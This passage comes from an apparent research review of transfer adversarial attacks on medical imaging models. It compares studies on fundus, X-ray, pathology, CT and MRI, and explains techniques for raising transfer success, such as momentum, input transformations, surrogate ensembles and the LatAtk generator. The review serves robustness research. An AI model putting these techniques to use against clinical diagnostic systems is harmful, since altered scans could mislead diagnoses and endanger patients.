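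| Architecture and attack | Surrogate trained on d1 | On d2 | On d2/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, FGSM | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Inception-v3, PGD | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121, FGSM | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121, PGD | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The average increase of 0.12 comes entirely from Inception-v3. For DenseNet-121, training the surrogate on the target's images made no real difference as long as the surrogate had enough training images. Halving that number weakened the attack sharply. This suggests the surrogate's quality may matter as much as data overlap, since a network trained on fewer images usually learns its task less well. The tables do not list the surrogates' accuracy, which would help separate the two effects.

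In one comparison from the lymph node task, the attack unexpectedly became stronger as the surrogate had less in common with the target. Under FGSM attacks from a DenseNet-121 surrogate, an Inception-v3 target had an AUC of 0.72 when the surrogate learned from d1, 0.70 with d2 and 0.64 with d2/2. This may be due to chance, because the researchers trained one surrogate for each condition, and *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* found with small photographs that two surrogates trained in the same way can transfer quite differently. Differences of a few hundredths between rows are therefore hard to interpret, but a difference such as 0.00 against 0.44 is probably too large to come from chance.

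The supplement may also contain a copying error. For lymph node patches, the Inception-v3 surrogates trained on d2 and on d2/2 have the same AUCs to two decimals in all four tests (0.62, 0.66, 0.75 and 0.78). It is possible, but would be odd, for two separately trained networks to match this closely by coincidence.

Neither Inception-v3 nor DenseNet-121 was consistently more robust. When the attacker's model and the target were both randomly initialized and shared an architecture and training images, the target's AUC under FGSM on fundus photographs was 0.29 for Inception-v3 and 0.45 for DenseNet-121. On lymph node patches, it was 0.47 and 0.37, respectively.

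### Targets trained on few images

A hospital or company with private data may have only a few thousand images. To simulate this, Bortsova and colleagues trained target models on d1/10 and surrogates on d2, so the attacker had about ten times as many images as the developer, with no overlap. Both models in each pair had the same type of initialization, either ImageNet weights or random weights.

| Both models' start | Architecture | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node patches |
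|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | Same | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Different | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random | Same | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random | Different | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Private data protected the pretrained fundus models very little. Their average AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 under attacks generated on a model with the same architecture. In the supplement, PGD reduced the DenseNet-121 target's AUC from 0.87 to 0.01.

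Bortsova and colleagues conclude that systems with private training data are less susceptible than otherwise identical systems with public data. Their evidence comes from the randomly initialized networks in the previous experiment. They did not repeat the comparison of d1 and d2 with pretrained networks, which are the usual choice in medical imaging. The 0.13 result applies to a developer who fine-tunes an ImageNet network on a few thousand private fundus photographs, at least if the attacker guesses the architecture.

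The AUC of the randomly initialized targets hardly changed under attack. For fundus photographs this means little, because the clean AUC was already low, at 0.61. The lymph node result is more interesting because that target had a clean AUC of 0.81 and lost only 0.03, while the target trained on all of d1 lost 0.20 under the same kind of attack.

One possible reason the transfer attack was less effective against the small-data target is that a network trained on little data learns different features from a surrogate trained on ten times as much. If so, an attacker might do better with a surrogate trained on fewer images, which the study didn't try. The target may also have smaller gradients. A white-box test would help distinguish these two explanations, since small gradients should weaken a white-box attack too.

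The results on lymph node patches also complicate the link between transfer and the benefit of pretraining. On the small training set, pretraining slightly lowered the clean AUC, from 0.81 to 0.79, but attacks between pretrained models did slightly more damage than attacks between randomly initialized ones.

Whether FGSM or PGD was stronger also depended on how similar the surrogate and target were. PGD was stronger between pretrained fundus models of the same architecture, reducing the small-data Inception-v3 target's performance to 0.08, compared with 0.27 for FGSM. FGSM was stronger between randomly initialized Inception-v3 models trained on the same images, reducing performance to 0.29, compared with 0.51 for PGD. This is consistent with extra iterations overfitting the surrogate, which weakens the attack little when the target is nearly the same model.

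### How much perturbation a transfer attack needs

Bortsova and colleagues chose $\epsilon = 0.02$ after testing six budgets on randomly initialized networks trained on d1. The table shows four of these budgets, with averages for same-architecture and different-architecture surrogates. The shuffled-noise rows show the FGSM results for the control described earlier.

| ε on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
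|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit steps | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Fundus photographs, FGSM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Fundus photographs, PGD | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Fundus photographs, shuffled noise | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, FGSM | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Chest X-rays, PGD | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Chest X-rays, shuffled noise | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
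| Lymph node patches, FGSM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Lymph node patches, PGD | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Lymph node patches, shuffled noise | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On X-rays, shuffled noise lowered the AUC by only 0.03 even at the largest budget, so image damage alone explains little of the attack's effect there.

The study's first authors judged visibility by comparing a sample of altered images with the originals side by side. They found the perturbation at 0.02 visible but subtle on X-rays and almost imperceptible on the other two types of image. They also calculated the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how similar two images look and is 1 for identical images. For FGSM at this budget, SSIM was 0.92 for fundus photographs, 0.95 for X-rays and 0.99 for lymph node patches, so by this measure the fundus photographs, rather than the X-rays, were the most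 altered.

The first authors knew what to look for and had the original next to the altered image, which a clinician would not have. A clinician might therefore miss a perturbation that the first authors could see. They recommend a blinded study with medical experts as a better test.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude from the budget experiment that transferred perturbations became visible before the attack reached high success, and that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack" without the target's weights. They contrast this with Ma and colleagues' white-box attacks, which needed a far smaller budget. The conclusion fits the randomly initialized networks in this experiment but not the study's pretrained fundus networks, where the attack completely reversed the ranking at the subtle budget of 0.02.

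Increasing the perturbation budget also had much less effect when the architectures differed. Under PGD attacks computed on a DenseNet-121, the lymph node AUC of another DenseNet-121 fell from 0.34 at $\epsilon = 0.02$ to 0.06 at $\epsilon = 0.06$, while that of an Inception-v3 stayed at 0.75. The extra perturbation apparently exploited weaknesses specific to DenseNet-121. However, FGSM from the same type of surrogate reduced the Inception-v3's AUC from 0.72 to 0.60, so the lack of effect under PGD was partly due to the attack. The study tested only two basic attacks, and better ones may not have this limit.

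### Surrogates from other hospitals, datasets and developers

The halves d1 and d2 came from the same collection, with the same mix of cameras or scanners and the same labelling procedure. A surrogate trained on another hospital's data would differ from the target in all these ways, which should weaken the attack further, although Bortsova and colleagues had no data to test this. A direct test would train the surrogate and target at different hospitals and keep everything else the same, but such tests are hard to find. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) still lists transfer across institutions, devices and datasets as future work, and its own attack uses gradients from the target classifier. Other recent studies cover parts of the question and only loosely support the pattern Bortsova and colleagues found.

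Ghamizi and colleagues' test of six chest X-ray models with different training collections is the closest in design. It can't settle whether the surrogate's training data matters, because the targets' ordinary errors, discussed earlier, may have hidden any effect.

Outside medicine, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tested surrogates and targets on simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, with training photographs from two search engines, Bing and Google. The source of the data affected how well attacks transferred, and according to the study, attackers who collect their own training images may have less success. This agrees with Bortsova and colleagues' result and extends it to data from different sources, but photographs of cats and dogs from two search engines are a poor substitute for scans from two radiology departments.

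*S⁴ST* (2024) used a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs from ImageNet to attack models that detect an enlarged heart in ChestX-Ray14 images. The targets included a DenseNet-121 pretrained on X-rays and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Comparing these two could in principle separate the effect of pretraining data from that of architecture. However, the experiment compared attack methods, and only 33 of its 500 test images showed the condition. With so few, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so small differences between targets would be unreliable.

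The other study, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, reports that everyday photographs can replace medical images when computing a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model on many images. It tested these perturbations against pretrained classifiers of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. An attacker without patient images is therefore less limited than one might expect. But this study varied the images used to compute the perturbation, while Bortsova and colleagues varied those used to train the surrogate.

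#### Models from different developers

The strongest recent evidence that attacks transfer between separately developed medical models comes from pathology. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge numbers of tissue images so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. The models came from four developers, who presumably used largely different slides.

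The researchers used 900 image patches of colorectal tissue to compute one universal perturbation on a single model, UNI2-h. They designed it to make the model's internal description of an altered image differ as much as possible from that of the original. They then added the same pattern to new images and measured how well a simple classifier could still identify nine tissue types from each model's output.

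| Model under attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (the source of the perturbation) | 97.4% | 12.3% | 87% |
| Virchow2 | 97.2% | 25.5% | 74% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% | 48.7% | 50% |

The last column uses the conversion from accuracy introduced earlier. Random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect on all seven models, so the damage did not come from noise alone.

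This need not contradict the finding that different training data weakens an attack, because the budget was 20/255, almost eight times that of Bortsova and colleagues, and the models still had a lot in common. All seven are vision transformers, and their classifiers were trained on the same collection of colorectal images. The 900 patches used to compute the perturbation also came from that collection. On images of other tumour types from a separate source, the same perturbation lowered accuracy by only about 20%. The study has no surrogate with a different kind of architecture and none trained on the target's own slides, so it can't show how much the different slides weakened the attack.

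#### Hospitals that train a model together

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together by exchanging weights without sharing their images. Their data differ, but an attacker at one hospital has weights very close to those the others use. Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* by dividing public brain scans or lymph node patches unevenly among three hospitals.

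In a companion paper by the same researchers, *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (2023), the attacker sees only their own hospital's data but knows the architecture and receives the shared weights in every training round. This is much closer to a white-box attack than anything Bortsova and colleagues tested.

On average across the hospitals, ordinary 20-step PGD changed 28% of predictions for meningioma, 52% for glioma (both brain tumours) and 61% for lymph node patches. A version that started from perturbations saved during the last ten rounds of training needed only one step and changed 64%, 71% and 91%. So uneven data did not stop attacks between hospitals that shared a model. The simulation had no hospitals with independently trained models for comparison, so it did not measure how much the shared weights helped.

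Two details make these percentages hard to compare with others. Darzi and colleagues count every changed label as a success, including a wrong diagnosis that becomes right, and the glioma model was wrong on 38% of images before any attack. Also, ordinary PGD took 20 steps of 0.001 from a random starting point, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.02 in a useful direction, although the budget was 0.05. The saved perturbations could use the whole budget from the start, which may account for part of their advantage.

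## Differences between imaging modalities

An imaging modality is a technique for making medical images, such as X-ray, MRI or dermoscopy. Studies of attacks on several modalities usually find that perturbations transfer better on some than on others, but the ranking varies between studies. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiment, transfer success was lowest on dermoscopy images, at 57% or somewhat more, compared with at least 84% on X-rays and almost 100% on fundus photographs. For Curl and colleagues' convolutional networks, transfer success was highest on dermoscopy images (95.4%) and lowest on X-rays (52.8%). For their transformers, it reached 100% on the same X-rays.

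The two studies used different images, tasks and networks, and the rates from Curl and colleagues probably include many errors that the models would have made without an attack. The disagreement between the studies is therefore weak evidence about dermoscopy, and a reversal within one study is more informative.

### The order changes with the starting weights

Bortsova and colleagues attacked three modalities with the same methods and $\epsilon$. The table shows the fall in the target's AUC, calculated from the averages in the previous section, for four of their eight combinations of starting weights and architecture.

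| Target's start | Surrogate's start | Architecture | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Same | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Random | Random | Same | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet | Random | Same | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random | Random | Different | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Each modality has the largest fall in at least one row. The lymph node patches are the least affected when both models are pretrained and the most affected when both start from random weights, a pattern that holds only when the models share an architecture. With random weights, the fall is 0.46 for the lymph node patches and 0.42 for the fundus photographs, a difference that could be chance. With pretraining, the falls are 0.26 and 0.94, and chance is a much less likely explanation for the change between the two conditions. Fundus photographs are more affected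 than X-rays in three of the rows, but less affected when only the target is pretrained.

The images, labels and budget are the same in every row, so the modality can't determine the order by itself. It may still matter, for example by changing how much a network keeps from pretraining, and the larger effect of the starting weights could hide a small direct effect. But neither pathology nor ophthalmology has a single transfer rate that would apply to a new pair of models.

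### What else differs between the image types

The best-supported cause is benefit from pretraining, because Bortsova and colleagues changed the starting weights and kept the images the same. Their experiment doesn't explain why pretraining helps on fundus photographs but not on lymph node patches. Training-set size alone doesn't explain the difference, although the lymph node networks had almost four times as many training images, which might have made pretraining unnecessary. Pretraining helped on fundus photographs with 39,000 training images but not on lymph node patches with 14,900.

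Training set size has a large effect within each modality, since the randomly initialized targets trained on a tenth of the images lost almost no AUC under attack. But those targets were also less accurate before the attack, so the comparison doesn't separate size from clean performance. The sizes also never match across modalities. The researchers could have removed this difference simply by drawing 39,000 lymph node patches at random.

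The lymph node results come closest to controlling for clean accuracy. Pretrained and randomly initialized networks both had a clean AUC of 0.87, but the attack reduced it to 0.61 for the pretrained networks and 0.41 for the randomly initialized ones. Transfer can therefore differ greatly between pairs of models with the same clean AUC. Comparing fundus photographs with lymph node patches gives a similar result. Both tasks have two classes, and the randomly initialized targets had clean AUCs of 0.86 for fundus photographs and 0.87 for lymph node patches. Under attack from the same architecture, their AUCs were also close, at 0.44 and 0.41, but under attack from a different architecture they were 0.55 and 0.71. The two tasks still differ in image resolution and number of training images.

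There is less evidence on how the number of classes affects attack success. Ma and colleagues varied this number for chest X-rays and found slightly higher success with more classes at a very small perturbation budget, but their attacks were white-box. In Bortsova and colleagues' study, the X-ray networks returned 15 outputs (14 findings and "no finding") and the other networks returned one decision, so the task and the modality changed together. An attack that raises the score of one finding may also lower another's, and the mean AUC combines the two effects. Training the X-ray networks on a single finding would remove this problem.

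None of these studies isolates the effect of resolution. The fundus photographs were 512 × 512 pixels and the X-rays 256 × 256. Under the linear approximation, more pixels can increase an attack's total effect for the same $\epsilon$, but this helps white-box and transfer attacks alike. Researchers could shrink the same fundus photographs to several sizes to test whether resolution also changes the agreement between two models' gradients.

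Preprocessing can also change what a perturbation budget allows. Curl and colleagues convert greyscale X-rays to three colour channels. An attack that treats the channels separately can give a pixel three different changes, which an ordinary greyscale file cannot store. CT values are in Hounsfield units, a scale of how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, and software usually maps a chosen window of that scale to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is therefore about 13 Hounsfield units for a 400-unit window and about 63 for a 2,000-unit window.

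### Equal budgets and equal visibility

A perturbation with the same $\epsilon$ is easier to see on some images than on others. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that colour, contrast, homogeneity and resolution may explain this, and they warn that the difference makes applications hard to compare. An attack may work better on one kind of image but also be easier to notice there.

In their budget experiment, transferred FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.02$ reduced the AUC to 0.44 on fundus photographs and 0.56 on lymph node patches, so the fundus networks look more vulnerable. But the attack altered the patches less, as measured by the structural similarity index (0.99, compared with 0.92 for the fundus photographs). If altering the patches as much required $\epsilon = 0.04$, their AUC would be 0.38, and the lymph node networks would look more vulnerable.

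Matching perturbation budgets by eye could give a different result. The study's first authors noticed the perturbation most on X-rays, so the X-ray budget would be smaller and the X-ray networks would look more robust than they do at an equal $\epsilon$. The index can't be used to decide which match is right, because no accepted value marks the point where people start to notice a change.

### Measuring success when the output is a mask

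Much of the evidence on CT and MRI comes from studies of segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel or voxel (3D pixel) of a scan to produce a mask outlining an organ or tumour. An attack can damage part of the mask and leave the rest correct, so there is no obvious threshold for counting it as a success.

Researchers usually report the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted mask $A$ and the correct mask $B$:

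$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} .$$

The Dice score is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no overlap. If an organ fills 1,000 voxels and the model also marks 1,000, of which 900 are correct, the score is 0.90. If an attack reduces the overlap to 700 voxels, the score falls to 0.70. That attack counts as a success if the criterion is a drop of at least 0.10, but not if the score must fall below 0.50.

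The same number of errors also lowers the score more for small structures. Adding 200 false voxels to a perfect mask of 1,000 lowers the score to 0.91, while adding them to a perfect mask of 10,000 lowers it only to 0.99. A dataset with many small organs can therefore look more vulnerable than one with a few large ones, even if the attack causes the same number of errors in both.

A second common measure, the 95% Hausdorff distance, is the 95th percentile of the distances between the two masks' surfaces. A cluster of false voxels far from the organ can raise it sharply while barely changing the Dice score. The two measures can therefore rank attacks differently by strength, as they do in the benchmark described below.

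The success of a targeted attack on masks should be measured by the overlap between the prediction and the attacker's intended mask. The average Dice score may barely fall even when the attack works perfectly, for example if the attacker wants to enlarge one structure and leave all the others alone.

### Early results on brain MRI and skin images

*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) tested transfer attacks on both classification and segmentation. It used adversarial examples to compare architectures on a harder test than ordinary images. Every attack came from an independently trained model, so the paper has no white-box results for calculating a transfer gap.

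The study used Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and MobileNet, fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, to classify ten kinds of skin lesion. It had 1,300 dermoscopy images and used half of them for training. To segment brain MRI, it trained SegNet, UNet and DenseNet on data from a set of 27 scans, with about a fifth of the patients held back for testing.

| Task and target | Unaltered images | Random noise | Average over transfer attacks |
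|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, Inception-v3 (accuracy) | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| Skin, Inception-v4 (accuracy) | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| Skin, MobileNet (accuracy) | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% |
| Brain, SegNet (Dice) | 84.2% | 59.5% | 47.0% |
| Brain, UNet (Dice) | 86.2% | 75.9% | 45.3% |
| Brain, DenseNet (Dice) | 86.1% | 84.8% | 66.7% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points on skin images, and Dice scores fell by 19 to 41 points on brain scans. The larger falls on brain scans are not evidence that MRI is more vulnerable, because accuracy and Dice measure different things and the two tasks also used different attacks, networks and amounts of data.

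The choice of attack alone made a large difference to how vulnerable dermoscopy appeared. On skin images, FGSM left Inception-v4 with an accuracy of 41% to 45%, depending on the surrogate, which converts to a minimum success rate of 44% to 49%. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the surrogate's label, left it with an accuracy of 70% to 77%, or a minimum success rate of 5% to 14%.

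Random noise also caused much of the performance loss. Paschali and colleagues matched its structural similarity to that of the adversarial images, and it reduced MobileNet's accuracy to 64.7%, lower than any transferred DeepFool attack did. On brain scans, noise accounted for about two thirds of SegNet's average drop in performance under attack.

The segmentation average combines three attacks with different goals. One was meant to turn the whole mask into background, another to change a small share of the pixels, and the third to enlarge a single structure. DenseNet's Dice score stayed between 79% and 82% under the third attack, but enlarging one structure changes the mask so little that the score could be this high whether the attack failed or worked as intended.

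### A benchmark on CT, MRI and PET/CT

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test of segmentation on four collections of three-dimensional scans:

- BTCV has 30 abdominal CT scans from one hospital, with 13 labelled organs.
- AbdomenCT-1k has 1,112 abdominal CT scans from 12 centres, with labels for the liver, kidneys, spleen and pancreas.
- ACDC has 150 MRI scans of the heart from one centre, with three labelled structures.
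- Hecktor has 524 scans of head and neck cancer from seven centres. They combine CT with PET, which shows metabolic activity, and the labels mark tumours.

The researchers trained six networks from scratch on each collection. UNet and SegResNet are convolutional, UNETR and SwinUNETR use transformers, and UMamba-B and UMamba-E combine convolutions with Mamba, a newer method for relating distant parts of a scan. The researchers used each network as both surrogate and target.

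Three of the attacks, FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, and CosPGD (a version of PGD for segmentation), changed voxel values by up to 8/255. The fourth, the volumetric adversarial frequency attack (VAFA), removes information from the scan's frequency components, which describe how quickly brightness varies from place to place. It is limited by $q_{\max} = 30$ instead of a cap on each voxel's change.

The table averages the Dice scores in the paper over the six targets. The transfer rows cover all 30 pairs of different networks.

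| Mean Dice score | BTCV (CT) | AbdomenCT-1k (CT) | ACDC (MRI) | Hecktor (PET/CT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scans | 77.1% | 77.9% | 84.1% | 73.0% |
| FGSM, white-box | 55.2% | 49.9% | 55.9% | 46.3% |
| FGSM, transfer | 71.9% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 59.0% |
| PGD, white-box | 35.6% | 30.0% | 22.6% | 34.1% |
| PGD, transfer | 74.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% | 61.5% |
| VAFA, white-box | 20.9% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 46.4% |
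| VAFA, transfer | 36.3% | 32.3% | 58.4% | 64.7% |

The CosPGD averages are within one point of the PGD averages. On BTCV, VAFA caused the largest white-box drop in Dice score, but PGD caused the largest increase in Hausdorff distance.

FGSM, a one-step attack, was weaker than PGD in the white-box setting but stronger after transfer. Averaged over targets, it transferred better than PGD for 22 of the 24 combinations of surrogate and dataset. The two exceptions used UMamba-B as the surrogate, on ACDC and Hecktor. Overfitting to the surrogate may not be the only reason, because FGSM also caused the largest perceptual change on most datasets, and part of its advantage may come from using more of the budget. Even so, transferred FGSM lowered the mean Dice score by only 5 to 8 points on the two abdominal CT datasets and the MRI dataset.

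#### What the benchmark implies about modality

The size of the transfer gap depended heavily on the attack. The heart MRI dataset had both the largest gap, 58 Dice points for PGD, and the smallest, 7 for VAFA. On Hecktor, the pixel attacks transferred better than on any other dataset, and VAFA transferred worst. The general lack of transfer that Malik and colleagues describe on Hecktor fits only VAFA; transferred FGSM, for example, lowered the Dice score there by 14 points.

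Transferred FGSM lowered the Dice score by 5.2 points on BTCV and 8.3 on AbdomenCT-1k. Both are abdominal CT datasets, so modality can't explain the difference between them. The score fell by 5.3 points on the heart MRI dataset, which was closer to the BTCV result than AbdomenCT-1k was. Hecktor may widen the range for CT further. Malik and colleagues call its task CT-based, so their models may not have used the PET images.

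The datasets differ more clearly under VAFA. When transferred to other networks, the attack lowered scores by 41 and 46 points on the two abdominal CT datasets, 26 on MRI and 8 on Hecktor. Much of the difference between CT and MRI was already present in the white-box results. The transferred fall was 73% and 78% of the white-box fall on the CT datasets and 78% on MRI, so VAFA was weaker on MRI but transferred about as well. On Hecktor, the transferred fall was only 31% of the white-box fall.

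The abdominal CT datasets can also give very different results at one attack budget and similar results at another. With UMamba-B as the surrogate, UNet as the target and $q_{\max} = 20$, VAFA lowered the Dice score by 2 points on BTCV and 40 on AbdomenCT-1k. At $q_{\max} = 30$, it lowered the score by 41 and 38 points. The white-box attack on UMamba-B was also weak on BTCV at $q_{\max} = 20$, so the difference at that budget probably comes more from a weak attack than from poor transfer.

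Shorter training may explain some of the results on Hecktor. Its networks were trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data), and all the others for 5,000. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from surrogates that fit their training data less closely, and training for fewer epochs could have loosened the fit of the Hecktor networks. Shorter training would not explain why VAFA transferred so badly.

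Transfer attack success depended more on the target model than on the dataset. On AbdomenCT-1k, FGSM perturbations from UMamba-B lowered the Dice score by 16 points on UMamba-E and by 3 on UNETR. The average drop for each of the four datasets ranged from 5 to 14 points. SAM-Med3D, a separate model trained on many kinds of scan, kept a Dice score of 65% to 67% on BTCV under transferred VAFA, while the six benchmark networks averaged 36%.

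Weak transfer between segmentation models also occurs outside medicine. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes it for street scenes and everyday photographs, and attributes it to differences in the features that models learn and to the way each model uses the context around a pixel.

### Ultrasound, mammography and newer MRI work

Recent work covers more modalities but doesn't yet make them easier to compare. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) develops two attacks specifically for ultrasound images and notes that earlier ultrasound studies mostly covered classification or used generic pixel changes. It describes black-box attackers as having access to a model's inputs and outputs, so its attacks are probably query attacks and not comparable with the transfer results above.

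*Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) examines FGSM and PGD transfer between variants of ResNet. Testing one family of networks on one clinical problem allows a comparison of those networks, but it can't separate the effect of the modality from that of the task. The task can matter a great deal. In Darzi and colleagues' federated simulation, ordinary PGD changed almost twice as many predictions for glioma as for meningioma, both on brain scans. The FGSM result for mammography mentioned earlier comes from a white-box test, so it doesn't measure transfer.

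### How to isolate the effect of modality

A controlled test would need several datasets for each modality. Let $G_{mdp}$ be the transfer gap on dataset $d$ of modality $m$ for a pair of models $p$. A simple model of the results is

$$G_{mdp} = \mu + M_m + D_{md} + P_p + e_{mdp} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ the effect of the modality, $D_{md}$ the effect of the particular dataset, $P_p$ the effect of the model pair and $e_{mdp}$ the remaining variation. With one dataset per modality, $M_m$ and $D_{md}$ always occur together, and no analysis can separate them. This is the situation for each classification study compared above.

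If the gap between white-box and transfer success rates has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across datasets of the same modality, the difference between two modalities' average gaps has a standard error of $10\sqrt{2/n}$ points with $n$ datasets per modality, ignoring other sources of variation. That is 14 points with one dataset per modality and 5 with eight.

The researchers would then match the conditions that might otherwise explain a difference:

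- Every target and surrogate trains on the same number of images, say 10,000, with the same overlap between their training sets.
- Every task has two classes in equal proportions.
- All images have the same resolution and number of channels, with a separate test of the original format.
- Each modality has the same architectures and the same combinations of pretrained and random starting weights, with several random seeds for each.
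- Clean AUC falls in the same narrow range for all targets, and likewise for all surrogates.

Clean accuracy is the hardest factor to match. Stopping a good model's training early or training it on fewer images would lower its AUC, but could also change how well attacks transfer. It would be better to choose tasks of similar difficulty and report how the gap varies with the accuracy that remains.

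Modalities should be compared at two perturbation budgets. The first uses the same $\epsilon$ for every modality, on a stated intensity scale. The second sets $\epsilon$ separately for each modality, so that clinicians who regularly read that kind of image identify the altered images equally often in a blinded comparison with the originals, for example 60% of the time when guessing would give 50%. White-box, transfer and shuffled-noise results at both budgets would show whether a difference between modalities comes from the gradients that two models share, the strength of the attack or general sensitivity to noise.

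Combined PET and CT scans allow a smaller test that needs much less matching. Researchers could train one set of networks on only the PET images and another on only the CT images of the same patients, with the same tumour outlines as labels. The number of patients, the anatomy and the classes would then be identical. Clean accuracy and visibility would still differ, but a skin clinic's photographs and a hospital's X-rays differ in far more ways.

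## Stronger attacks without access to the target's weights

Most of the low transfer rates described so far come from FGSM and PGD, which were not designed for transfer. Bortsova and colleagues, for example, tested only these two. If a better attack on the same targets closed most of the transfer gap, the gap would reflect weak attacks and offer the models little protection. Researchers have published many methods for improving transfer, and a few medical studies have tried them. Query attacks are another option if the attacker can submit trial images to the target.

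### How the methods reduce dependence on one surrogate

PGD follows the surrogate's gradient at one point, and part of that gradient is specific to the surrogate. The newer methods are designed to keep the part that other models share.

Momentum does this by adding up gradients from successive steps:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta', x^{(t)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta', x^{(t)}, y)\|_1} .$$

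The attack then moves each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The division gives every gradient the same total size, and $\mu$ sets how much the older ones count. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and one pixel value has scaled gradients of 3, 3 and −4 in the first three steps. At the third step, PGD lowers the value, but momentum raises it because the sum is still positive, at 2. A direction that recurs along the path is less likely to be specific to one point on the surrogate's loss surface.

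Variance tuning uses gradients from earlier steps and from random images close to the current one. At each step, it averages the gradients at several of these nearby images and uses the difference between that average and the current gradient to correct the next step. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of narrow peaks in the surrogate's loss but preserves broad slopes. The method requires many more gradient computations.

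Input transformation averages the gradient over altered copies of the image, which may be resized or shifted. A method called Admix blends in a small share of another image. Each copy produces different values inside the network, so the effect is like using several slightly different surrogates. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of an edge in one copy will fail on the others.

A surrogate ensemble averages over real models instead. Suppose that each model's gradient consists of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length $\sigma$, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Averaging $K$ surrogates keeps the shared part and shrinks the private parts to a combined length of $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's is then

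$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)(1+\sigma^2/K)}} .$$

With $\sigma = 3$, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.10, four give 0.18 and nine give 0.22. Even an unlimited number would give only 0.32, because the target also has a private part that no surrogate contains. In this simplified picture, better methods improve transfer but can't reach the white-box effect at the same budget. Real surrogates often share training data and pretraining, so some of their peculiarities don't cancel. The target also has to be left out of the ensemble, and Curl and colleagues probably didn't do this.

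Attacks with feature-level losses aim to disturb the values in a middle layer of the surrogate, like the attack by Inkawhich and colleagues described earlier. They target a middle layer because the last layers are more specific to one model. Some versions first estimate which features matter most for the correct label and concentrate on those.

### LatAtk, an attack on the lesion

*LatAtk*, published in November 2025, applies the feature-level idea to skin and retinal images. Its attack, also called LatAtk, trains a separate network, the generator, to produce perturbations. The training has three unusual elements:

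- A segmentation network outlines the lesion, and the attack leaves every pixel outside the outline unchanged.
- A class-activation loss rewards changes in the surrogate's activation map, which shows the regions that most support the correct label.
- A texture constraint penalises changes in local binary patterns, a code that records whether each of a pixel's eight neighbours is at least as bright as the pixel itself.

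The generator minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda_{\text{CAM}} L_{\text{CAM}} + \lambda_{\text{LBP}} L_{\text{LBP}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the surrogate's ordinary classification loss, $L_{\text{CAM}}$ the change in the activation map and $L_{\text{LBP}}$ the change in texture. The weights are $\lambda_{\text{CAM}} = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{LBP}} = 0.5$. Only the class-activation loss is meant to improve transfer. The lesion mask and the texture constraint are there to make the attack harder to see.

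The researchers used HAM10000, a collection of dermoscopy images with seven diagnoses, and APTOS 2019, a collection of fundus photographs with five stages of diabetic retinopathy. They also regrouped each dataset's labels into two classes. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet and Inception-v3 each as a surrogate for attacking the other three. The table shows the published rates averaged over these 12 pairs. SMIA, the only baseline designed for medical images, is meant to stabilise the model's predictions during the attack.

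| Mean transfer rate | Skin, 7 classes | Skin, 2 classes | Retina, 5 classes | Retina, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.0% | 22.6% | 78.2% | 80.7% |
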